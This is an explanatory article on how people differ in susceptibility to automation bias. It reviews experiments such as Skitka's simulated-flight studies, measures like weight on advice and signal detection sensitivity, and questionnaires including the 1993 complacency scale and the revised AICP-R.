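# Individual differences in susceptibility to automation bias

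## What automation bias is and how people could differ in it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking other available evidence. Psychologists began to study it under that name in the 1990s, mostly in aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over much of the work of watching instruments and diagnosing faults. The same problem now comes up when people work with AI, such as when a radiologist reads scans with a program that marks suspicious areas or a civil servant signs off decisions that a model has drafted.

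Many organisations deal with AI errors by having a person review the system's output before it is used. They might choose the most experienced member of staff, the one with the best score on a reasoning test, or a sceptic who has never liked computers. Any such choice assumes that people differ, in lasting and predictable ways, in how readily they let a wrong output through. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. If they are right, a reviewer who is prone to it may do little to prevent errors.

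### The basic terms

Someone sees a sunny forecast on a phone and leaves the umbrella at home without looking out the window at the black clouds. This is a small example of automation bias, because the person relied on the forecast instead of the evidence available to them.

The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the aid, as when a driver follows the satnav past a no-entry sign into a one-way street. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when someone sends a letter that says "I will meat you" because the spell-checker underlined nothing.

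Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. A driver who reads messages at motorway speed while the car keeps its own distance from the traffic is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong.

Overreliance means following an aid when it is wrong, for whatever reason. A tourist who can't read the language, has nobody to ask and orders from a mistranslated menu has over-relied on the translation app, but had no way to check it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that an error counts as automation bias only if evidence against the aid was available to the person. They would also exclude errors made under an unreasonable workload. The paper also describes the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice after seeing the system fail. This matters when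 choosing reviewers, because someone who rejects all of an aid's advice makes no commission errors but is useless as a reviewer.

### Students, gauges and an imperfect aid

To show that an aid makes people miss things they would otherwise have caught, an experimenter needs a comparison group without the aid. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published such a comparison in 1999. Skitka gives the fullest account in *Automation*, a final report to NASA whose first study matches the published one in design and numbers.

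Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They gave most of their attention to a joystick task, keeping a symbol lined up with a moving circle. They also had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or get them wrong, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

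Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events on which it stayed silent, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same events. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Students without the aid never received those instructions, so the 65% has no comparison figure. The gap between 41% and 3% is therefore clearer evidence that the aid itself caused errors.

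Despite the new errors, the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 for the unaided group. The students followed the aid even though they did not think it infallible. On average, they guessed that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%.

These were students earning course credit, with nothing at stake, but Mosier and Skitka's group saw much the same in professional pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, even after a reminder that five other indicators of fire were available.

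The averages hide a wide spread between people. Skitka gives percentages for the 39 aided students in the analysis, which convert to these head counts:

| Wrong instructions obeyed, out of six | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

Some of this is luck, because with only six events, people with identical tendencies would still get different scores. But if every student had had the same 65% chance of obeying each wrong instruction, about three of them should have obeyed all six, and nine did. So the students seem to have differed in their tendency to obey, at least within a single session on a single task. Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that some people might be innately more vigilant than others, as a question for later research.

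### Where the person comes in

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and proposed the model that much of the field still uses. Researchers had treated complacency as a failure of monitoring and automation bias as a failure of decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A similar withdrawal of attention causes many of the errors people make with decision aids.

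In their model, both problems result from an interaction between the system, the situation and the person. The system's influence depends on whether the aid recommends a specific action or only supplies an analysis, and whether it shows a confidence level for each case. The situation includes workload, time pressure and who is accountable for the result. Because individual differences are one influence among several, a trait that seems important in a hurried task with an aid that recommends specific actions may have little visible effect in a calm one.

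People's interaction with an automated aid also changes over time. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that experiencing the aid's failures affected people more than experiencing it working well. Because people's behaviour depends partly on how the aid has performed before, it is hard to infer a fixed trait from a single session.

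Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias occurs in both novices and experts (whether expertise gives any protection is discussed later) and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Training may still reduce it. In a second study with 144 students, Skitka explained the two kinds of error to some of them beforehand. Those students obeyed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Neither the explanation nor having a second crew member reduced omission errors.

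In recent work with AI, automation bias varied with both the task and the person. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and also when they held favourable attitudes to AI.

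Researchers disagree about why automation bias happens, and the cause affects which personal characteristics should matter most. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between using the aid as a shortcut to save mental effort and trusting it more than its performance warrants. If people are taking a shortcut, measures of thinking style and attention should identify those at risk, but if they trust the aid too much, questionnaires about trust in machines should do better. Both explanations may well be true of different people, or of the same person on different days.

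### Four ways to differ

Imagine a reviewer who compares AI summaries of patients' letters with the letters themselves. One summary gives the wrong dose of a drug. Whether the reviewer catches it depends on at least four things, and people could differ in each:

- their general attitude to machines, meaning the trust or suspicion they bring before they have seen this system at work;
- how much they check, meaning how often they open the letter at all;
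- their skill at spotting the error, meaning whether they notice the wrong dose with the letter in front of them;
- their willingness to override, meaning whether they then change the summary, although the system has usually been right and they are unsure of themselves.

The last three correspond fairly closely to the three routes to a commission error that Manzey and colleagues describe. Some people do not look up the information they need. Others look at it without taking it in, which the researchers compare to "looking-but-not-seeing". Others take it in and discount it. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly distinguish weak automation bias, which is following an aid without consulting the evidence, from strong automation bias, which is following it while aware that the evidence points the other way.

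How much each route contributes surely varies by task. Manzey and colleagues review two earlier experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in the other. Most of them had not looked up the readings that would have exposed the mistake, though a minority followed the aid even after checking everything they needed to. Incomplete checking therefore explained most of the errors in that task. Skill would probably matter more in a task where the evidence is already on the screen but hard to interpret.

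This is why a predictor of one thing need not predict another. Suppose one reviewer opens the letter in 90% of cases and then recognises half of the errors, while another opens it in only 50% of cases but recognises 90% of the errors. If both correct 95% of the errors they recognise, each catches about 43% of all errors. The second reviewer would score far higher on a test of medical knowledge, and the first would rank far higher in a log of opened letters. Neither measure would predict the number of errors caught, because both reviewers catch the same share.

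Attitudes are further removed from behaviour. The pilots who shut down an engine in the simulator because of a false fire message rightly said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough, on its own, to diagnose a fire. Beliefs about computers do seem to matter in some conditions. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in early work by Skitka's group, belief in the superior judgement of computers strongly predicted compliance with wrong advice when people could see all the relevant data. When people had to look for the data, Skitka's group thought that vigilance and effort mattered far more. The same questionnaire could therefore predict compliance in one laboratory but not in another, even if both studies were done correctly.

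### Reading the statistics

Most of the evidence on who is prone to automation bias comes in the form of four statistics.

A standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread around the average. In the table of wrong instructions obeyed, the average is 3.9 and the standard deviation is about 1.7, so a student who obeyed between two and five was not unusual. If all the students had been equally prone to obey, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.2. The standard deviation is also a unit for measuring differences between groups, so a gap of 0.85 errors here would be half a standard deviation.

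A correlation, written *r*, describes how closely two measures go together across people. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Among Skitka's aided students, those who felt more strongly that the aid had let them off-load responsibility tended to make more omission errors (*r* = .44). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 65 of every 100 people in the upper half on one will also be in the upper half on the other, compared with 56 for a correlation of .20 and 50 for no correlation. With only 39 students, the estimate is uncertain, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .14 to .66. The correlation also does not show what caused what. The students answered the questionnaire after the flights and may have been describing what they had just done.

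Skitka's students also estimated how often the aid had given a wrong instruction. These estimates correlated at −.44 with commission errors, so higher estimates went with fewer errors. It appears that students who noticed more failures obeyed fewer wrong instructions. In the discussion, Skitka interprets the correlation the opposite way, as if the students who thought the aid most dependable had erred least, but that does not fit the measure as the table labels it.

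Variance explained is the square of the correlation between two measures. It gives the share of the differences between people on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other can account for. A correlation of .44 explains 19% of the variance and leaves 81% to everything else, including chance. A correlation of .20 explains 4%.

An odds ratio compares the odds of an either-or outcome in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a simulator study from 1992 in which 75% of pilots with an automated checklist wrongly shut down the healthy engine, against 25% of pilots with a traditional one. The odds of the mistake were 3 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 3 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of 9, although the mistake was only three times as common with the automated checklist. When an outcome is frequent, as wrong decisions often are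 in these experiments, the odds ratio makes a difference look larger than the percentages do.

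## How to measure one person's susceptibility

To measure how readily someone follows wrong advice, researchers mostly use a procedure that psychologists developed to study advice between people. The participant answers a question alone, sees the aid's advice and then gives a final answer. Some of the advice is wrong, and the experimenter can count how often the participant switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

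In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, answering once before and once after seeing a classifier's prediction, and earned 12 cents for every correct decision. Half also saw which words had influenced the prediction. The classifier's overall accuracy was 86%, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that its advice was wrong on eight. Asking for an answer both before and after the advice has become the norm. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

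The first answers supply an unaided baseline, meaning how the same person does on the same kind of case without the aid. A baseline can also come from a separate session. In Peters and Scharlau's *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), participants sorted images alone in one session and sorted the same images with AI advice in another. For datasets without first answers, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates the effect of the advice by comparing advised participants with a control group that had no AI. A control group is good enough for averages, but it can't show what a particular reviewer would have answered without the advice.

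### Counting agreement and changes of mind

The crudest measure is the agreement rate, the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* uses it for conversations with ChatGPT, and separately counts how often students accept incorrect advice. The separate count is necessary because someone who knows the subject will match an accurate AI most of the time, even if they ignore its advice.

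The wrong-advice acceptance rate looks only at the cases where agreement is a mistake:

wrong-advice acceptance rate = cases where the person follows wrong advice ÷ all cases with wrong advice

One measure is the share of an automated aid's wrong recommendations that a person follows, which was 65% for the students in Skitka's study. This score doesn't distinguish people who abandoned a right answer to follow the aid from people who would have made the same mistake without it.

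The switch rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports as the "switch fraction", leaves out cases where the person already agreed with the AI:

switch rate = cases where the person changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the AI's

This measure excludes coincidental agreement but counts good and bad changes of mind alike. Someone who corrects five mistakes because of the AI gets the same score as someone who abandons five right answers because of it.

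For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a town has 20,000 inhabitants, reads an AI estimate of 30,000 and settles on 24,000 has a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. A low weight may reflect knowledge rather than independence of mind. In three studies with 793 people in total, Schultze and colleagues (2018) found that assertive people who thought themselves competent took less advice but also made more accurate first estimates, so they had less reason to change them.

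### The paired measures

Schemmer and colleagues proposed scoring good and bad changes of mind separately:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

Both measures leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI. Relative self-reliance is the natural first measure to check for automation bias, but it isn't enough on its own, because a stubborn person who never changes an answer scores 100%.

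The hotel-review results show why relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance should be read together. Among participants who saw no highlighted words, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance was 30%. This means that people who were initially right switched to wrong advice in 28% of cases, while people who were initially wrong switched to right advice in 30%. These similar rates suggest that participants could not tell when the advice was wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that they could. Participants' unaided accuracy was 55.5%, not much better than chance, so they probably had little basis for judging the advice.

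The paired measures also leave few usable cases. If a participant with that accuracy sees eight pieces of wrong advice, they will have been right before seeing the advice in only four or five cases, and their relative self-reliance is calculated from those cases alone.

### Two reviewers and three rankings

Suppose two reviewers work through the same yes/no cases, and the AI is wrong on 20 of them. Reviewer A accepts 12 of these errors and reviewer B accepts 8. In their first answers, made without the AI, A got 8 of the 20 cases wrong and B got 2. Assume that neither reviewer corrects a mistaken first answer when the AI agrees with it.

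| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Cases wrong without the AI | 8 | 2 |
| Errors the advice caused | 4 | 6 |
| Cases right without the AI | 12 | 18 |
| Share of those lost to the advice | 33% | 33% |

A accepted more of the advice than B, 12 times against 8, but the advice caused more errors for B, 6 against 4. B would also have got more cases right without the advice. Each of them got a third of those cases wrong because of it, so their relative self-reliance is the same, 67%.

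B lets fewer errors through than A, so an employer who wants to minimize errors would do better to choose B. However, the wrong advice did more damage to B's work than to A's. In these figures, the two reviewers are equally likely to abandon a correct answer. If B is an expert and A a novice, a study could therefore report that expertise protects people, makes them more susceptible or has no effect, depending only on which score it uses.

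### Sensitivity and readiness to object

Many reviewers either object to an AI's output or let it through, without giving an answer of their own. For this kind of checking, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, recommend signal detection theory, which measures separately how well reviewers can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones and how willing they are to object.

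It needs two proportions. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of correct outputs they object to. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 becomes about −1. Then:

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

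A higher *d′* means that the reviewer is better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. A higher *c* means that they need more evidence before they object. Here are three more reviewers, each with 20 wrong outputs and 80 correct ones:

| | Wrong outputs objected to | Correct outputs objected to | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer C | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Reviewer D | 16 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
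| Reviewer E | 10 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 1.96 | 0.98 |

C and D catch errors equally often, but D objects to most outputs, whether right or wrong. A test that scores only caught errors would rate them the same, and so, as Peh and colleagues put it, "rewards suspicion". E can tell good outputs from bad almost as well as C but misses far more errors because E is so reluctant to object. This reluctance looks most like automation bias.

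Accuracy would not reveal the difference in susceptibility between E and C, because both are right on 88 of the 100 outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this objection to the usual performance and agreement scores. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes between following the AI and telling good advice from bad.

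Whether E is too reluctant to object depends on the job, since the same habits might suit film recommendations but would be dangerous with drug doses. Peh and colleagues calculate the best threshold for objecting by multiplying the odds that an output is right by the harm of a needless objection relative to that of a missed error. If the AI is right 19 times in 20 and a missed error is no worse than a needless objection, a reviewer should object only when what they see is at least 19 times as likely with a wrong output as with a right one. If a missed error is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1.

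A low *d′* can come from poor skill or from not checking, and only a record of what the reviewer looked at can distinguish the two.

### How many faulty cases a test needs

Many classic experiments on automation bias gave each person only one or two automation failures. That is enough to compare group averages but too few to rank individuals. With a single failure, everyone scores either 0 or 1. When nearly all the pilots in Mosier and Skitka's simulator shut down an engine after a false fire message, the test could hardly distinguish one pilot from another.

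Reliability is the measure of how consistently a test ranks the same people, from 0 to 1. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how it grows as a test gets longer. If one case has reliability *ρ*, then *k* similar cases have

reliability = *kρ* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

Suppose one faulty case has a reliability of 0.10, meaning people's results on any two such cases correlate at 0.10. A test with ten cases then has a reliability of 1.0 ÷ 1.9, or 0.53, so nearly half the variance in scores is still due to chance. Reaching 0.80, a level test designers often aim for, takes 36 cases.

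The 0.10 is an assumption, but the number of Skitka's aided students at each score allows a rough check. A standard formula, Kuder–Richardson 21, compares the observed spread of scores with the spread expected by chance. It gives a reliability of about 0.64 for the six wrong instructions together, or about 0.23 for a single instruction.

| Faulty cases per person | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
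| Reliability if one case has 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Reliability if one case has 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

By the more optimistic figure, about 14 faulty cases would be enough. But that figure comes from 39 students in a single session, and a student who decided early to trust the aid may have followed its advice throughout without being trusting in general.

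The formula also assumes that the cases are interchangeable and that earlier ones don't change the person, and neither assumption holds very well here. Manzey and colleagues found that experiencing an aid's failures changes how people use it, so a reviewer may treat the tenth error differently from the first. Peh and colleagues cite a long-standing finding in performance testing that how well people do on one task only weakly predicts how well they do on another. Thirty-six faulty hotel reviews might therefore measure very precisely how someone handles hotel reviews but reveal little about how they handle X-rays.

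### Whether people keep their rank

Researchers have two common ways to check a test's reliability directly. A split-half check scores each person on two halves of the same test and correlates the two sets of scores. A retest gives people the test again days or weeks later, so its result also reflects changes in the people over that time.

The closest retest involved a human adviser. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) had 39 healthy adults play a lottery game twice, two weeks apart. In each of 153 rounds, participants saw the true odds and a video of an adviser who was sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. The share of rounds in which they followed the advice had a retest reliability below 0.5, compared with 0.61 for their accuracy at the game. Measurement noise explains part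 of the low reliability, and the researchers suspect that people's state on the day explains some of the rest. Each participant also played once in a brain scanner and once wearing electrodes, which probably lowered reliability further. Still, if over 150 rounds don't give a stable ranking, adding cases within one session may not be enough to produce one.

For AI advice, published figures of either kind are scarce, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have barely explored how reliance develops over time. Most of the figures that exist are for questionnaires. For example, *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports retests of 92 people after one week and 122 after two weeks, using a 13-item scale on which people describe their own habits.

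*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz, 2026) is the most serious attempt to build a behavioural test of individuals. The researchers gave 780 employed adults in Türkiye 24 workplace scenarios with AI recommendations of varying quality. Scores reflected one dominant general component, which suggests that the scenarios had something in common. The scores also correlated at .41 with a separate measure of decision quality. The researchers took both measures at the same time, so the correlation can't show whether the same people would score highest a month later. They want replication before anyone uses the test for consequential decisions.

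Nobody yet knows how stable a person's susceptibility to wrong AI advice is. It could be a lasting trait that short tests measure badly, or it could vary with the task and the day.

### How the test can change the behaviour

To get enough faulty cases, testers use seeded errors, which are mistakes they deliberately put into an aid's output to see whether the person catches them. Peh and colleagues first tried instructing an AI model to state a falsehood about the test materials, but the model refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the attempted deception. They now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied. They favour errors that are common in machine-written summaries, such as claims the source doesn't support, and include true but surprising statements alongside them so that people can't do well merely by being suspicious.

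Choosing how many errors to seed is harder. At a realistic AI accuracy of 95%, a reviewer would have to work through 720 cases to see 36 errors, which would take 12 hours at one minute per case. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this by making half of the advice wrong. But participants who notice how often the advice is wrong should object far more readily than they would with a 95% accurate AI. The test may therefore overstate how many errors they would catch with that AI.

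Warnings can also affect scores. Peters and Scharlau told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, and those participants did worse than those given neutral instructions. The order of the cases may matter too. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, trust declined over one series of cases and stayed fairly steady over another. To rank people, a tester should therefore give everyone the same cases in the same order.

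Some convenient designs are unsuitable because they give people different amounts of wrong advice. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, participants compared the populations of six pairs of countries, and the AI always recommended the country they had not chosen. Someone who initially got five right therefore received five pieces of wrong advice, while someone who got two right received two. Their scores for accepting wrong advice are based on different numbers of trials, depending on how much geography they know.

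Even asking for a first answer can change the behavior being measured. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found this effect among trainee teachers. Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying the AI's input and showing it selectively reduced overreliance but also led people to disregard correct advice more often. The standard procedure may therefore make people look more independent than they are at work, where the AI's answer is usually on the screen from the start. Collecting the baseline in a separate session, as Peters and Scharlau did, avoids most of this problem, though participants may remember some of the cases.

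### Stated intentions and chatbots

Some studies measure what people say they would do instead of what they do. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), for instance, measures "intended reliance", people's stated willingness to rely on a system for later decisions. Intentions are related to actions, but not closely enough to substitute for them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated at .425 with how often people followed the AI's recommendations, which leaves about 82% of the variance unexplained.

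A person's real choices in a low-stakes game may not predict their choices in serious work. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants resisted wrong advice somewhat less when the stakes were higher, as measured by relative self-reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Consulting a chatbot is also easily confused with accepting its answer. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions and checks every reply uses AI a lot but shows no automation bias. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) separately measured whether people chose to get advice and how closely the wording of their answers resembled it. Similar wording is still weak evidence of bias, because people may copy the good parts of a reply and fix the rest. In this study, though, participants who took the advice did not check it thoroughly and missed key information.

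Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that the usual scores fail in longer conversations with a chatbot, because these often have no first answer, no single recommendation and no one moment of decision. A person may also accept half a paragraph and reject the rest. Among other things, they propose controlled studies that plant errors in the chatbot's output and track whether people verify it, for example by clicking on its sources. A tester would then know whether a reviewer who missed an error had looked at the evidence.

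## Questionnaires on complacency and trust in technology

Testing one reviewer's susceptibility with seeded errors can take a day or more, while a questionnaire takes a few minutes. Psychologists have been writing such questionnaires since the early 1990s. Respondents usually rate how far they agree with statements about machines, and their score is the average or total of those ratings. Some questionnaires measure complacency potential, a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little. Others measure propensity to trust, a person's readiness to trust machines before having experience with a particular one.

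A scale must be valid to be useful for choosing reviewers, meaning its scores must predict what people do when an aid is wrong. Researchers have more often checked whether a scale's statements measure the same thing and how its scores relate to other questionnaires.

### The 1993 complacency scale

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the Complacency Potential Rating Scale in 1993. According to Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), they gave 20 statements to 139 undergraduates and then to another 175. One statement was that people save time by using ATMs instead of bank tellers. Another was "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller."

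The scale's developers reasoned that people who think well of automation may accept it early on and never reconsider, which the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. But people can agree with the scale's statements simply because they are true. One statement is that automatic landing systems have made air travel safer, and a pilot could strongly agree with it and still check the instruments every few seconds.

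The developers tested whether the scale measured one attitude or several by using factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike. Gawron reports that the analysis found five groups among the 20 statements, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, count 16 statements in four groups: confidence, reliance, trust and safety. Many later researchers ignored the groups and calculated a single total.

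Merritt and colleagues tested both versions on 475 online respondents, and neither worked well. They used several measures of fit, including the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect match and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The four-group version scored 0.71 and the single total 0.76. The groups had also lost much of their internal consistency, a form of reliability that reflects how closely people's answers to the statements in a group go together:

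| Group of statements | Internal consistency, 1993 | Internal consistency, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | .82 | .71 |
| Reliance | .85 | .39 |
| Trust | .89 | .38 |
| Safety | .95 | .34 |

Merritt and colleagues suggest several reasons. The original 139 students were too few to establish the groups firmly. Some statements concern video recorders and library card catalogues, which many respondents no longer used. The 1993 article also prints only 12 of the 16 statements, and Merritt's team could not obtain the other four, so they did not test the complete scale. The 12 statements together had an internal consistency of .74, which is tolerable for research, but it is unclear what a total score on this scale now measures.

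### General trust and the expectation of perfection

In Merritt's 2011 Propensity to Trust Machines questionnaire, respondents rate six statements, for example that they normally trust machines unless given cause for doubt, or that they mostly distrust them. Among the same 475 respondents, the questionnaire's internal consistency was .89, and the statements fitted a single factor well (fit index of 0.98). Respondents leaned towards trust on average, scoring 3.92 out of 5.

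In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to the available measures, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) explain that propensity to trust matters most before people have any experience of a system, and less as they gain it. Measuring propensity may therefore help to predict how a new reviewer will treat an unfamiliar AI system in the first week, but even a good measure should predict less about the same reviewer six months later. Kohn and colleagues also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from the act of relying on a system, which also depends on other things.

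The Perfect Automation Schema measures a more specific belief, that automation is infallible. The idea came from a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, who observed that people with this belief lost more trust than others after seeing automation make mistakes. In 2015 Merritt and three co-authors turned it into a ten-item questionnaire with two parts. One part, "high expectations", includes the statement "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions", and the other, "all-or-none thinking", includes "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

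In the 2015 research, only all-or-none thinking predicted how far trust fell after an error. A reviewer who thinks this way might accept an AI system's output until its first obvious mistake and then reject good advice along with bad. High scores could therefore indicate a risk of algorithm aversion as much as of automation bias.

The results for the schema were weaker in 2019. The internal consistency of its two parts was only .69 and .64, even after the researchers dropped the reverse-worded statements, which had also caused problems in 2015. The two parts correlated at .60, compared with .05 and .38 in the two earlier samples, so it is doubtful that they measure separate beliefs in every population.

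### The revised complacency scale

Merritt and colleagues wanted a new complacency scale because the theory had changed since 1993. Most researchers now followed Parasuraman and Manzey in treating complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to manual ones, and the 1993 scale's questions about cash machines had little to do with that shift.

The revised Automation-Induced Complacency Potential scale (AICP-R) has ten new statements about using and watching automation, none of which names a particular technology. Many specify that the respondent is busy, because the researchers expected nearly everyone to claim to watch an automated system if they had nothing else to do. The researchers tried the scale on 500 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 50 cents each. After removing 25 people whose answers looked careless or extreme, they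 used half of the remaining sample to find groups of related statements and the other half to check those groups.

The statements fell into two groups of five, and this structure fitted the data acceptably (0.92 on the fit index). *Alleviating Workload* covers handing work to automation, as in "Automation should be used to ease people's workload." *Monitoring* covers watching automation, as in "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." Its name is misleading because a high score means the person sees little point in monitoring.

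The two groups of items correlated at .14, so people who like to delegate work to machines are hardly more likely than others to think they can stop watching them. Merritt and colleagues therefore recommend treating the two groups as separate scales. Alleviating Workload correlated at .54 with the 1993 scale, and Monitoring at .05. The 1993 scale seems to have mainly measured enthusiasm for using automation and largely not measured people's willingness to watch it.

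To see what each questionnaire predicted, the researchers asked respondents to imagine being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or flying a full passenger jet on autopilot. Respondents rated how often they would monitor the system, from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). A negative correlation in this table means that people with higher scores intended to monitor less:

| Scale | Internal consistency | Correlation with intended monitoring |
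|---|---|---|
| 1993 complacency scale (12 statements) | .74 | −.08 |
| Propensity to Trust Machines | .89 | −.15 |
| Perfect Automation Schema: high expectations | .69 | −.25 |
| Perfect Automation Schema: all-or-none thinking | .64 | −.09 |
| AICP-R: Alleviating Workload | .84 | −.07 |
| AICP-R: Monitoring | .77 | −.38 |

The 1993 scale alone explained about 1% of the variance in intended monitoring (adjusted for the number of predictors). Adding the two new scales raised this to 14%, and nearly all of the gain came from the Monitoring scale. In a harder test, all the older scales plus a measure of how much people like multitasking together explained 6%, and adding the new scales raised this to 16%.

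The article is inconsistent about the direction of the result. Merritt and colleagues describe people with high Monitoring scores as "less complacent" in one passage and as having "lower preferences to monitor" in another. The wording of the statements and the response scale show that people who agreed that monitoring is a waste of time said they would monitor less. The abstract also gives the correlation as −.42, which is the regression coefficient; the simple correlation is −.38.

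Some correlation between the two questionnaires was almost guaranteed, because respondents filled in both at one sitting and the statements closely resemble the outcome. Someone who has just agreed that watching automation takes time away from more interesting things would contradict themselves if they then claimed to watch a self-driving car constantly.

The link to behaviour is probably much weaker. If Monitoring scores affect behaviour only through intentions, and intentions predict actual monitoring about as well as self-reported reliance predicted compliance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (*r* = .425), the scale would correlate with actual monitoring at around .16 and explain less than 3% of the variance. This is a rough guess, because the two studies measured different things.

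Merritt and colleagues called for studies that compare AICP-R scores with eye movements or with the time people take to notice a failure. They also wanted the scale tested on professionals such as pilots, since their own respondents mostly knew automation from things like in-car navigation. Seven years later, published tests of AICP-R against real monitoring, or against the acceptance of wrong AI advice, are hard to find, so it is still unclear whether the scale predicts either.

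### Scores against real behaviour

Researchers have tested the 1993 scale against behaviour, mostly in a simulated flight task. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a typical version. The participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred and pumps fuel between tanks, while automation monitors four engine gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occur every ten minutes, and the automation handles 14 of them. In the other two, the pointer on a gauge shifts but the green "OK" light stays on, and a participant who doesn't notice and press the right key within ten seconds has made an omission error.

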